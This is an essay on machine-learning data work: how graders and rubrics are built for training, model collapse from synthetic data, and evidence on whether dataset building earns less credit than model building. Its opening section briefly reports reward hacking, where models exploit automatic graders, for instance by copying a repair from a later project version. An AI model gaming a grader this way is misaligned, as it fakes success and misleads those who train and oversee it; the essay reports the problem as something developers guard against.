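No annotator labels anything in these systems, but programmers did the data work earlier when they wrote the software, described its faults and wrote the tests that now serve as labels. Few other professions leave behind so many problems with automatic checks. Accountants' files, for example, rarely include a test that fails when a tax return is wrong.

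Models learn to exploit automatic graders, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program might find the repair in a later version of the project and copy it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of a good environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve. Where no test exists, a second model can grade the answer against a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain. Some companies also have models write the rubrics, although Kourabi and Patel found in January 2026 that people still wrote most of them.

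### Training models on what models produce

Synthetic data, which are examples generated by a model, are cheap and plentiful. But a model trained only on another model's output inherits that model's gaps, and over many generations of models these gaps can accumulate into what researchers call model collapse.

When models are trained on synthetic data, rare cases disappear first, and chance alone can remove them. Suppose 1% of patients have an unusual lesion, and a model generates 100 synthetic records, each with a 1% chance of containing it. The chance that none of the records contains the lesion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, a model trained only on those records cannot generate the lesion, so it is missing from every later generation.

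Errors in common things build up as well. Take a very simple model that only estimates the average size of a lesion from N measurements. If the measurements have variance σ², a measure of their spread, the estimate has an error variance of σ²/N. Now the model generates N new measurements around its own estimate, the next model learns from those alone, and so on. Each generation adds a fresh sampling error to the errors it inherited. After n generations:

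error variance = n × σ²/N

After ten generations the error variance is ten times its initial value, and it keeps growing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the same kind of decline in real language models in a 2024 Nature article. They trained each model on text from the previous one, and after several generations a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

The usual reply is that developers don't throw their real data away. Suppose each generation adds its synthetic measurements to the pool and keeps everything that was there before. The nth batch is then only 1/n of the pool, so its sampling error moves the average by 1/n as much and adds only 1/n² as much variance:

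error variance = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²/N

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. After ten generations it is 1.55, compared with 10 when each generation replaced the last. The pool also keeps the original records, including those that show the rare lesion. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found that keeping 10% of the original data reduced the damage to a minor loss.

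The reply holds for random errors, but a consistent bias is harder to contain. If every model overstates lesions by the same amount b, keeping the old data slows the drift, but the error after n generations is still b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit. After ten generations the error is about 1.9b, compared with 9b when each generation replaced the last. Only new measurements or an outside check on the synthetic ones can correct the bias. The coding systems have such a check because programs can be tested, which is one reason synthetic data has worked well there. Mixing in real data also requires knowing which data are real, and that gets harder as model-written text spreads across the web and paid annotators submit model-written answers.

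### What people still do

Most of the paid human work at the leading AI companies is now setting problems and deciding what counts as a good answer. In Kourabi and Patel's account, contractors design tasks in their own field, write model solutions, specify how to score attempts and sometimes grade the results. The experts for one set of tasks that OpenAI built to test models on professional work had 14 years of experience on average. One founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill in instructing models mattered more for this work than skill in machine learning.

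People also determine whether a task can be done. A common way to train a model is to have it try the same task many times and reinforce whatever the successful attempts did. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, and the developer can't tell from the scores whether the task is very hard or broken. Interviewees therefore wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When there is none, a second expert can try the task without seeing the answer. If the expert succeeds, the developer knows the task is worth keeping until the model improves.

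## Is data work valued less than model work in machine learning research?

Many researchers say that data work is valued less than model work, but "valued" can mean at least four things: academic credit (citations, prizes and places in respected journals and conferences), attention in papers, career reward (jobs, promotion and pay), and money from funders and companies. Data work can get one of these without the others. For example, a company may pay millions for a dataset that gets no citations because nobody outside the company has seen it.

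Some researchers have valued data highly but placed little value on the work of making it well. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on how the field builds and uses datasets. They describe a turn towards collecting ever larger amounts of data from the web and hiring non-expert crowdworkers to label it, while researchers dismissed skilled annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire".

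### What dataset curators report

Much of the evidence that data work is undervalued comes from interviews, including a 2021 study that gave the debate its slogan. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built machine learning datasets. One participant said that data is "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". Another described a "lack of general disciplinary value of datasets as contributions" and a total lack of time and resources to find suitable annotators and work closely with the labels.

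Several participants talked about money. One said it was hard to convince anybody to spend thousands on a set of recordings. Another said no university or company wanted to spend millions a year maintaining a dataset after its release. The same participant had offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to annotate radiology images and still struggled to recruit them.

These people know the work well, and their complaints match those in the earlier interviews. But the interviewers asked about challenges and trade-offs, so they were bound to hear complaints. Every participant had also built a dataset intended to be fair, for example by covering more countries or skin tones, and some of their complaints were about neglect of fairness. One said that colleagues never discussed whether a dataset had to be fair. Someone who built a large dataset without that aim might have had an easier time. The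 study also had no comparison group of model designers, who may also feel underappreciated. The interviews are therefore good evidence that many curators feel undervalued, but they reveal little about how much less data work is valued than model work.

### Academic credit

Papers that describe a dataset instead of reporting findings were cited less than other papers in one study of the Mining Software Repositories conference, where researchers analyse the records that software projects leave behind. The conference has had a track for these data papers since 2013. The study, *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues, 2020), compared 78 data papers with a random sample of 78 other papers from the same years. The data papers had a median of 5 citations and a mean of 9.8, compared with a median of 10 and a mean of 16.9 for the other papers.

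The comparison is fair in that both groups of papers come from the same conference and years, but it has two weaknesses. Most of the other papers study software, so it does not directly compare data work with model work. Length may also matter, because the conference has generally limited data papers to about four pages, less than half the length of a full research paper. In *Examining Citations of Natural Language Processing Literature*, Mohammad (2020) found that long papers at the main natural language processing conference had two and a half times the median citations of short ones. A difference that large could account for the whole gap between data papers and the rest.

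Mohammad's figures for language research as a whole are just as hard to interpret. Papers at LREC, a conference devoted largely to language datasets and evaluation, have fewer citations than papers at the most selective conferences. But LREC deliberately accepts a larger share of submissions, which would lower its typical citation count whatever the papers were about.

Shared tasks are evidence to the contrary. In a shared task, organisers define a problem and release a dataset, and competing teams build systems and write papers about them. Mohammad found that many papers by organisers and winning teams received large numbers of citations, while most papers by the other teams received far fewer. The organisers, who supplied the data, thus often got more credit than most of the people who built models for it.

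The most famous datasets are cited even more. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group introduced in 2009, has tens of thousands of citations. Most data papers can still have low citation counts, because citations are extremely uneven. In Kotti and colleagues' sample, one data paper had 158 citations, about a fifth of the total for all 78. Without it, the mean would fall from 9.8 to 7.9, while the median would hardly move. The most cited paper in the comparison sample had 107 citations, although the typical paper there had twice as many as the typical data paper.

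*Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017) gives an example of how unevenly datasets are used in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Google Scholar listed 10,600 papers mentioning MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. The paper's own team had released a dataset with details of 9.4 million articles and 308,146 recommendations. In two and a half years, 31 people asked for it, and as far as its makers knew, none of them published anything based on it. MovieLens suggests that a dataset can make a researcher famous, but the median dataset is a better guide for someone deciding whether to spend six months building one.

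Citations are also unevenly spread among model papers, and the most cited model papers have more citations than the most cited dataset papers. In 2025, *Nature* ranked a paper on ResNet, an image-recognition network, first among the most cited papers of this century. Its makers trained and tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, but their paper has far more citations than the one that introduced ImageNet.

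Citations are also a poor record of use. Kotti and colleagues found 1,169 citations to 81 data papers and read the citing works to see how the data had been used. Only 440 of the citations involved use, and most of the rest mentioned the dataset as an example. A single collection of records from the code-sharing site GitHub accounted for 165 of the 440 uses, and 28 of the 81 datasets had no recorded use. Winning a prize doesn't guarantee that a dataset will be used either. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), which examined datasets about students and teaching, found that two winners of a dataset prize had been used six times each and another only once.

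Data work probably earns less academic credit than model work for the typical dataset, but not for the most successful ones. It is unknown how much of the typical gap is due to the subject and how much to shorter papers and less selective venues.

### Attention in papers

Two studies checked what papers report about their labels. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined 164 papers about classifying Twitter posts, of which 74 used new human labels. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) did the same for a random sample of 200 papers that applied machine learning in the natural sciences, medicine, the social sciences and the humanities. Of these, 45 used new human labels. The table shows the share of papers in which the studies' readers could not find each item.

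| Missing from the paper | Twitter papers (74) | Papers across disciplines (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 24% | 42% |
| What instructions the annotators had | 47% | 49% |
| Whether the annotators had any training | 85% | 84% |
| Whether several people labelled the same items | 46% | 69% |
| A link to the labelled data | 89% | 89% |

None of the 11 Twitter papers that used crowdworkers mentioned the workers' pay. In the second sample, only six papers said that more than one person had labelled each item, and three of those reported how well the annotators agreed. The other 42 papers gave readers no agreement score to help them judge the labels.

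The readers in these studies were mostly students, and they often disagreed at first. In the second study, all the readers initially gave the same answer to a question 48% of the time on average. Most disagreements arose because one reader had spotted a detail that others had missed. The group then discussed and rechecked the disputed cases, so the final figures are more reliable than the initial agreement suggests.

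Papers sometimes omit labelling details for innocent reasons. In the second study, journal articles scored an average of 0.53 on a completeness scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for conference papers, which are usually shorter. Researchers in a field with a well-known labelling standard may also follow it without saying so. More importantly, neither study scored how fully the same papers described their models, so the results show that researchers report labels badly but not that they report models any better.

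In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined which qualities papers present as desirable. They read more than 3,500 sentences from the 100 most cited papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and identified 59 values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Careful data work was not among the most common values. Efficiency included needing less data or fewer labels, so some papers treated data mainly as something to minimise.

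This is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears, because Birhane and colleagues read only each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and authors usually describe their data in the middle. Researchers presenting a faster training method also have little reason to praise the labels they used. For influential papers, the study does establish which qualities authors thought would impress their readers.

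*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Jiang and colleagues drew up a list of ten values from 100 abstracts, then used word lists to detect those values automatically. Abstracts in artificial intelligence subfields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalisation and novelty. Data quality was not on the list, so the program could not detect it. Jiang and colleagues noticed that researchers use phrases such as "create a dataset" to imply novelty, which suggests that researchers expect some credit for making a new dataset, but not for making it well.

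### The same few datasets

Most researchers can avoid making data because someone else has already made it. In Geiger and colleagues' second study, 141 papers trained their own classifier. Of these, 41% reused an existing human-labelled dataset and 27% made new human labels. Reuse saves money and makes results comparable, but it lets many researchers build a career without labelling anything.

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated this reuse is. It analysed 26,691 papers from 2015 to 2020, grouped into 133 tasks such as sentiment analysis, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. This number, which economists use to measure income inequality, is 0 here if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one.

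Suppose a task has five datasets, which papers use 11, 5, 2, 1 and 1 times. The average is 4 uses. There are ten ways to pick two of the datasets, and the average difference in use across the ten pairs is 4.8. With the correction for small samples that Koch and colleagues applied:

Gini = average difference / (2 × average use) = 4.8 / (2 × 4) = 0.60

That was the median for a task by 2020. Using a statistical model that allowed for each task's size and age, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. The increase was smaller in language research, where the estimate could be a rise or a fall depending on how they set up the model.

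Later work in other fields also found that use is concentrated on a few datasets. In *LAND*, Cohen and Marcireau (2026) examined 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds cameras and other devices inspired by the nervous system. Using citations as a stand-in for use, they found a Gini coefficient of 0.65 in 2025, the highest so far. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that a few widely reused benchmarks dominate its field. *DataFinder* (2023) found that, in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that use public data use at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a collection of driving recordings.

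Credit is uneven everywhere, so concentration alone does not show that the field undervalues data work. Cohen and Marcireau note that their figure of 0.65 is close to the one for scientific citations in general. Another finding by Koch and colleagues is stronger evidence. In most tasks, most papers used datasets originally made for a different task, even though researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed. If data quality means fitness for a particular use, many researchers were passing over data made for their problem in favour of data that reviewers would recognise. They may have had good reasons, since a well-known benchmark allows comparison with earlier results and a purpose-made dataset can still be bad. But someone who builds a dataset to fit a problem closely can't count on others to use it.

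Documentation gets little attention too. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where people share data and models. Only 30.9% had any written description, and 6,578 had an empty description file. The documented datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Good descriptions may attract users, or people may describe a dataset only once it is popular.

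Of the four senses, attention has the most direct evidence. Researchers often leave out basic facts about their labels, and they emphasize other qualities in their most influential papers. We lack a study that scores the same papers on how well they describe both their data and their models.

### Career reward

There is much less evidence about how data work affects careers. Curators say that it does little to help theirs, but no good study has followed comparable researchers, some building datasets and others building models, and compared their jobs and salaries.

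In Kotti and colleagues' survey of 76 researchers who had written data papers, 70% said that one took them between one and six months of work. The typical data paper at the conference received five citations. Most respondents nevertheless said they wrote data papers because it was a worthwhile way to contribute and because they expected others to appreciate it. But they had all published at least one dataset, so the survey missed anyone who had decided it was not worth the trouble. Many had also collected the data for another project, so a data paper gave them an extra publication for less work.

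Fei-Fei Li is the obvious counterexample to the claim that data work is undervalued. ImageNet made her one of the best-known researchers in the field, and she went on to direct Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory. But the 2009 ImageNet paper appeared only as a conference poster, and the dataset became famous mainly after 2012, when a neural network trained on it won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin. Even a dataset this successful needed a successful model to make its value obvious, and many datasets are never used to train one.

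Pay is hard to compare because job titles don't separate the two kinds of work. Annotators may earn under $2 an hour, specialists hired to write tasks up to $200 an hour, and a few researchers at AI companies reportedly get packages worth tens of millions of dollars. Deciding what a model should train on can be an important part of those researchers' jobs, though they are usually thought of as model builders. The pay gap between annotators and researchers also reflects differences in country, training and bargaining power, so it doesn't measure how much data work is valued relative to model work.

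A career penalty is plausible, then, and many curators believe in it, but nobody has measured it well.

### Does data take up 80% of the time?

People who say that data work is underrewarded often add that it takes up 80% of a project, which would mean that most of the work earns little credit. The figure predates the current AI boom. People often cite Tamraparni Dasu and Theodore Johnson's 2003 textbook on data cleaning for it, and a 2014 *New York Times* article gave a range of 50 to 80%, based on interviews and expert estimates.

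The most widely quoted survey came from CrowdFlower in 2016. The company sold data labelling, so it had an interest in the answer, and it surveyed only about 80 data scientists. Its report gave 60% for cleaning and organising data and 19% for collecting it, a total of 79%. But the chart was headed "What data scientists spend the most time doing", so the 60% may be the share of people who named cleaning as their biggest task. Someone could name cleaning while spending only a third of their time on it, so its share of the group's time could be far below 60%. Cognilytica, the source of another 80% figure, studied the market for data preparation and labelling tools, and companies selling those tools welcomed its reports.

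Larger surveys give lower numbers. A 2018 survey by Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, drew nearly 24,000 responses. Respondents reported spending about 40% of their project time gathering and cleaning data and about 20% building and choosing models. In surveys by Anaconda, a software company, the share of time spent loading and cleaning data was 45% in 2020 and slightly under 40% in each of the next two years. These figures are still estimates from memory by people who chose to respond, and Anaconda sells tools to data scientists, so time records would be better evidence.

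The surveys suggest that data scientists spend around 40% of their time preparing data, roughly twice as much as they spend building models. That is still a lot of time for work that papers describe so briefly. The surveys also leave out paid annotators. If a team of five engineers spends 40% of its time on data, and 20 annotators work full-time on the same project, data work takes up 22 of the 25 full-time jobs, or 88%. The 80% figure is therefore too high for data scientists alone, but may be too low when annotators' hours are included.

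### Money

The strongest evidence against the claim is that companies pay heavily for data. Rough estimates put spending on human data at over $10 billion in 2025, and buyers of training environments pay four to five times as much for exclusive access. A buyer who pays that premium must think competitors would gain from having the same data. Several developers also bought less from Scale AI after Meta took a 49% stake in it, to keep Meta from learning what data they wanted.

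Companies guard their data as well. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of how the company built the training dataset, and cited competition as one reason. The report also left out the model's size, architecture and training method, so the omission of the data details doesn't show that OpenAI valued the data more than the model.

Meta's Llama 3 is a better test. In 2024 Meta released the trained model for download and described its architecture in detail, but withheld the training text. Several Chinese developers have made similar choices. Giving away the model while keeping the data suggests that the data is more valuable, but companies also have a legal reason for secrecy. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work without permission, and a published list of sources would help them. The premium for exclusive access is better evidence,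 because a company that only feared lawsuits would have no reason to pay it.

An organization can spend heavily on data and still undervalue some of the people who make it, as annotators' pay shows. A company that buys a dataset can hope to earn the money back from a better product, but a university group that maintains a public dataset bears the costs while everyone else shares the benefits. This is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues' participants said in their complaints about maintenance, although their accounts can't establish how much research funders spend.

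The leading AI companies, then, do not undervalue data financially, since they treat good data as worth buying and keeping secret. Academic research may well undervalue it financially, as curators there describe struggling to pay for datasets that anyone could use.

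## Why does model work get more credit?

Researchers have offered six main explanations for why model work earns more academic credit than data work: model gains are easier to measure, methods apply to more problems than datasets do, people stop noticing data that works, low-status workers do much of the data work, courses skip it, and the field came to value the quantity of data over the care taken with it. The explanations are mostly compatible, and no study has tested them against one another. Emily Denton and Alex Hanna, who both worked at Google at the time, co-wrote most of the critical papers discussed below, so agreement among those papers is only partly independent.

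### How researchers received ImageNet

The best-documented case is ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li began the project after joining Princeton as an assistant professor in January 2007. She had already built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, checking the images herself over a few months. Other researchers had adopted it as a benchmark. For ImageNet, she took about 22,000 nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and set out to collect pictures of everything they named.

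A mentor told Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, "I think you've taken this idea way too far", and advised her "to grow with your field" instead of leaping ahead of it, according to passages from her memoir cited in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Federal funders turned down her proposals, and according to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021), a critical history of ImageNet, reviewers commented that the only good thing about the project was that she was a woman. But Kai Li, a senior professor of computer systems, championed the project when few others did, according to Schwarz's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (2025). Schwarz also quotes Olga Russakovsky, who worked on ImageNet as a graduate student: "Prestige comes from building models." She said most people wondered why collecting a dataset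 would be intellectually interesting.

After the 2009 paper got only a poster session, Li turned the dataset into a contest. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011, and each year's winner barely improved on earlier work. Li began to wonder whether the project had failed. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network whose top five guesses included the right answer 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous winner. Within months Google had paid $44 million for the company the three formed.

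The sceptics reasonably argued that the algorithms of the day could not make use of so many pictures, and the first two contests seemed to prove them right. But better networks had also had little effect without the big dataset. In 2011 DanNet, a network of the same general kind as AlexNet, won four image-recognition contests on smaller datasets, but Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* notes that these wins did not change the field. The 2012 result needed a large neural network, a large dataset and graphics processors fast enough to train the network on that data.

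This makes it hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the data. If all three ingredients are necessary, removing any one of them loses the whole result, so the same argument would give each of them all the credit. Economists sometimes divide a joint gain using the Shapley value, which averages what each ingredient adds over every possible order of adding them. With three ingredients there are six orders. The last ingredient added always produces the whole gain, and each one comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

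Nvidia released the software that opened its graphics processors to scientific work in 2006, Li's group published ImageNet in 2009, and AlexNet came after both. Observers saw accuracy jump when the network appeared, so the network looked like the breakthrough. Yet its design differed little from networks that Yann LeCun had built in the 1990s. The main difference was size, since AlexNet had 60 million parameters and LeCun's 1998 network had 60,000. If someone had been able to run a network that large in 2005, people might now remember ImageNet as the breakthrough.

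Much of this history comes from Li and her colleagues, who have good reason to remember the people who doubted them. It is also the history of a dataset that succeeded. Some mentors must have given the same advice about datasets that were a waste of time, but people rarely write about those.

### Model gains are easier to measure

New models are easy to compare because they come with benchmark scores, and anyone can see that 85% beats 75%. Hardt (2025), in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls competition over such scores the main way machine learning has advanced. Datasets are used to measure the models, but there is no agreed score for the quality of a dataset.

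Improving a test set can even lower a model's score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 retinal photographs, and the graders missed mild disease in 50 of them. A model trained on similar labels misses the same 50, so the test counts those answers as correct. If the model makes 50 other mistakes, it scores 95%. A curator then spends months correcting the labels, and the same model scores 90% because the 50 missed cases now count as mistakes.

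Readers sometimes credit the benefit of better labels to something else. Someone glancing at Krause and colleagues' results, for example, would probably attribute a gain to the sharper eye images, though it was visible only with the consensus labels.

This explanation does not account for mathematical theorists, who get credit without a leaderboard score. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, argues that two kinds of work dominate the field, benchmark improvements and theorems about simplified settings such as networks of infinite width. Researchers may therefore reward whatever a reviewer can check. Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges a similar defence, that people value benchmark gains and theorems because they are harder to manipulate and easier to judge consistently. A reviewer can follow a proof or compare two scores, but does not have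 time to inspect 14 million labels.

Data can be scored too. Researchers can train the same model on two versions of a dataset and compare the results on a third set that everyone trusts. This is harder than reading a leaderboard, because it takes more computing power and somebody has to have made the trusted set, but the difficulty is partly a matter of habit.

### Methods seem more general

A method can spread to problems its inventors never considered, while a dataset seems tied to one task. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) illustrates this with the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its inventors first demonstrated it on a translation benchmark called WMT'14, and other researchers then used it for images, games and much else. Yao counts more than 160,000 citations for the Transformer paper and about 1,300 for the WMT'14 report. By the same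 count, even ImageNet, perhaps the most influential benchmark, has less than a third of AlexNet's citations. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because researchers who use a benchmark don't always cite its report, and ImageNet's citations are split between the 2009 paper and a 2015 paper about the ImageNet contest.

Model work may get more credit partly because people prefer the general to the specific, a preference older than machine learning. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) argues that building a dataset is a form of engineering, and that Western culture has long ranked engineering below science because engineering depends on context and changes with time. Dataset curators seem to share this preference. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) analyses 114 publications about computer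 vision datasets and concludes that curators valued universality over attention to particular places, tasks or audiences. If so, curators seek credit by making their datasets look general, even when a narrower dataset would suit its use better.

But datasets can also be useful beyond the task they were built for. Researchers trained networks on ImageNet and then adapted them to other tasks for which they had far fewer pictures. The MusicNet paper cites ImageNet as an inspiration for its own dataset of 330 classical recordings, which has more than a million annotations marking when each note sounds. Koch and colleagues' finding that most papers borrow datasets from other tasks is further evidence of reuse, although borrowed data may suit the new task poorly.

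The comparison also favors methods, because it sets the most successful method of the past decade against a benchmark that wasn't chosen for its success. Most new methods are never used beyond the problem they were invented for. Yao observes that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, an algorithm's performance often depends heavily on the environment it was developed in. Generality explains why the best methods outrank the best datasets, but not why a minor method should outrank a minor dataset.

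### People notice infrastructure when it breaks

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that datasets are infrastructure, which few people think about until it fails, and that a vicious circle keeps their standing low. Once researchers agree on a benchmark, they hold the data fixed and compare algorithms. They document the differences between algorithms because that is where they compete. The dataset seems to need no explanation, so its documentation stays poor. With little to read about how it was made, researchers take the dataset for granted, value the work even less, and have less reason to document the next one.

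They compare this with software companies. Users see the product, and managers can count its clicks and views. The networks, data centres and testing tools underneath get little notice until they fail, and then they get the blame.

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare popular datasets to the fruit fly in biology, a model organism that is available, easy to handle and fairly simple. Because everyone uses it, people can forget that it stands in for something more complicated. Denton and colleagues also point out that what one person takes for granted can be another's daily concern. For example, an annotator arguing over a retinal grade knows that somebody made the labels.

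There is some evidence for the circle. Scheuerman and colleagues found that most papers introducing datasets said little about data practices and focused instead on the method or model they were proposing, so the neglect begins with the people who made the datasets. Paullada and colleagues give an example of what can go missing. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by following the published procedure, the new set had different statistical properties. Much of the difference came from a choice that looks minor in a methods section, which was how to combine several annotators' answers into one label. If six of ten annotators accept a picture, for example, it is included under a rule that requires five but not under one that requires seven.

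However, some infrastructure gets plenty of credit. Researchers select Adam, a 2014 procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, with a word or two of code, so it is barely visible in use. Yet the paper that introduced it is among the most cited in the field. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that users can't see the learning algorithm either, so invisibility to users cannot be the whole explanation. Something must first have drawn researchers' attention to the algorithms and away from the data. Easy measurement is a good candidate, and the circle would then have made the imbalance worse.

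### Low-status workers do much of it

When an organisation hands a task to people with little pay or standing, others may come to see the task as unskilled, and the credit goes to whoever designed the project. The ImageNet team's search for annotators shows how this can happen. Li first planned to use Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. The team considered having algorithms do most of the sorting but decided against it because the labels could be no better than the algorithms of the time. They then turned to Mechanical Turk, where some 49,000 workers from 167 countries did the labelling in about two years.

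*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* examines how the creators spoke of these workers. Li called them a "godsend", but the project's publications did not name them or disclose their pay. The instructions treated recognising an object as something anyone could do at a glance, and the team settled disagreements by majority vote. On that view, it doesn't matter who does the work, so there is nobody in particular to thank. In a 2010 talk, the creators did raise the question of whether they were "exploiting chained prisoners", on a slide with a cartoon of a convict. They defended the arrangement with figures suggesting that most workers were earning extra money alongside a full-time job.

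The workers may also have known things the designers did not. Paullada and colleagues mention the artist Everest Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching every clip in a large video dataset from MIT. Pipkin argued that the curators of huge datasets can know the contents less well than the people paid to label them.

This explains well why annotators get no credit, but less well why the professors and graduate students who design datasets get too little. Li's senior colleagues at Princeton objected that the project was too ambitious for a junior professor, which has nothing to do with the status of annotators. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since organisations tend to outsource tasks they already consider easy. To help separate the two, researchers could compare the reception of datasets labelled by medical specialists with that of crowdsourced datasets of similar size and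 quality. If the annotators' status matters, the specialists' datasets should earn more respect.

### Courses hand students clean data

A student on a typical machine learning course downloads a dataset that someone else has cleaned, labelled and split. The marks depend on the model. After a few years, the student sees data as something that comes with the assignment and modelling as the skill. Some students keep this view when they go on to review papers and hire staff.

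CIFAR-10 is a good example. It contains tiny pictures in ten categories, including frogs, trucks and ships, and Hardt reports that more than 15,000 papers have used it for evaluation. A researcher could use it for years without facing any of the problems a curator has to solve.

The evidence about courses comes mostly from textbooks. Hutchinson and colleagues say that the leading ones devote little or no space to data, and that the field does not recognise data work as a specialism. Denton and colleagues give the standard 2016 deep learning textbook as an example. Yao independently complains that the classic reinforcement learning textbook is "all about algorithms" and contains almost nothing about the environments in which models learn.

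Still, a handful of textbooks is weak evidence about what shapes people's values. Authors may leave data out because researchers already undervalue it, in which case courses pass on the attitude but didn't create it. Authors also have a practical reason to leave it out, since a chapter on grading retinal images would be of little use to someone who works with speech. And a skill can be prestigious without being taught in courses. Few universities can teach students to train a model on thousands of processors, yet AI companies pay very high salaries to people who can do it.

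### The field came to believe in scale

In 2009 three Google researchers, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued in an essay called "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" that in language tasks, simple models with a lot of data tend to beat elaborate models with less. They said researchers should use the text already on the web instead of waiting for someone to annotate it. Later papers borrowed both the idea and the title. In 2016 Jonathan Krause, Li and others showed in a paper on the unreasonable effectiveness of noisy data that web images without careful labels could still train a good classifier. A year later, researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon reported excellent results from 300 million images that Google had collected internally.

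Researchers who believe that more data fixes most problems have little reason to spend time inspecting it. Paullada and colleagues argue that researchers came to assume enormous scale makes a dataset general and objective, although every dataset has its own limits and biases. They borrow the term "laissez-faire" for the resulting attitude to data collection. A data scientist in a study they cite said, "if it is available to us, we ingest it". In such a culture, a team can get credit for having the most data but very little for knowing what is in it.

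A belief in scale can't explain where the gap came from, because the dates don't fit. Li recalled that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and if anything her colleagues believed in scale too little when she got a cool reception in 2007 and 2009. ImageNet was also not careless by the standards of its time. Its creators estimated that only about 10% of image search results showed the right object, so finding a thousand good pictures of a wombat would mean checking about ten thousand. They paid three people to look at each image they kept. Later researchers copied the dataset's size more readily than they copied this checking.

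The belief was also often correct, as large, noisy datasets did train better models than small, clean ones in many cases. But how much label quality matters depends on what the labels are for. Noise that training can average out is much more troublesome in the labels used to judge whether the model works. Krause's own work reflects this difference, since he led the painstaking study of retinal grading the year after the noisy-data paper.

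### Is the lower credit deserved?

The field may be roughly right to give model work more credit. Yao argues that inventing methods used to be harder than defining tasks. Inventing backpropagation, the technique for working out how to adjust each parameter in a network, took real insight. Benchmark makers mostly turned things people already did, such as translating or playing chess, into tests. If credit is supposed to encourage difficult work that others can build on, methods deserved more of it.

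Hardt gives stronger evidence, though for a slightly different conclusion. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, full of noisy material from the web. They then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order on this messy dataset as they had on the carefully verified ImageNet. Their accuracy figures did not carry over, but these often differ even between similar datasets. This suggests that the lasting knowledge from the benchmark era was about models, and that some of the care put into the data made no difference to it.

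That finding supports the existing order, but it has two limits. A hospital needs to know how many diseased eyes a program will miss, which a ranking doesn't show. The finding also applies only to large differences between well-known designs. Diaz-Rodriguez cites research in which the winner often depended on the choice of test set, and small leads are presumably the most likely to be reversed.

The defence is weaker for language models. Hardt points out that a worse model may win because it was trained for the test. Developers also combine many tasks into one ranking, which can make the order unstable. Suppose models A and B are ranked on three tasks. A comes first on two and second on the other, for an average rank of 1.33, while B averages 1.67. Now add two weak models that finish behind both on the first two tasks but beat A on the third, where B is still first. A drops to fourth on that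 task and its average becomes 2.00. B stays at 1.67 and takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Because decisions about what to include can reverse the result, the work of making them deserves scrutiny and, if done well, credit.

Many datasets deserve little credit. Kotti and colleagues found that some are never used, and rewarding every release would produce more of those. Most model papers have the same problem, which is a reason to judge both kinds of work by what comes of them.

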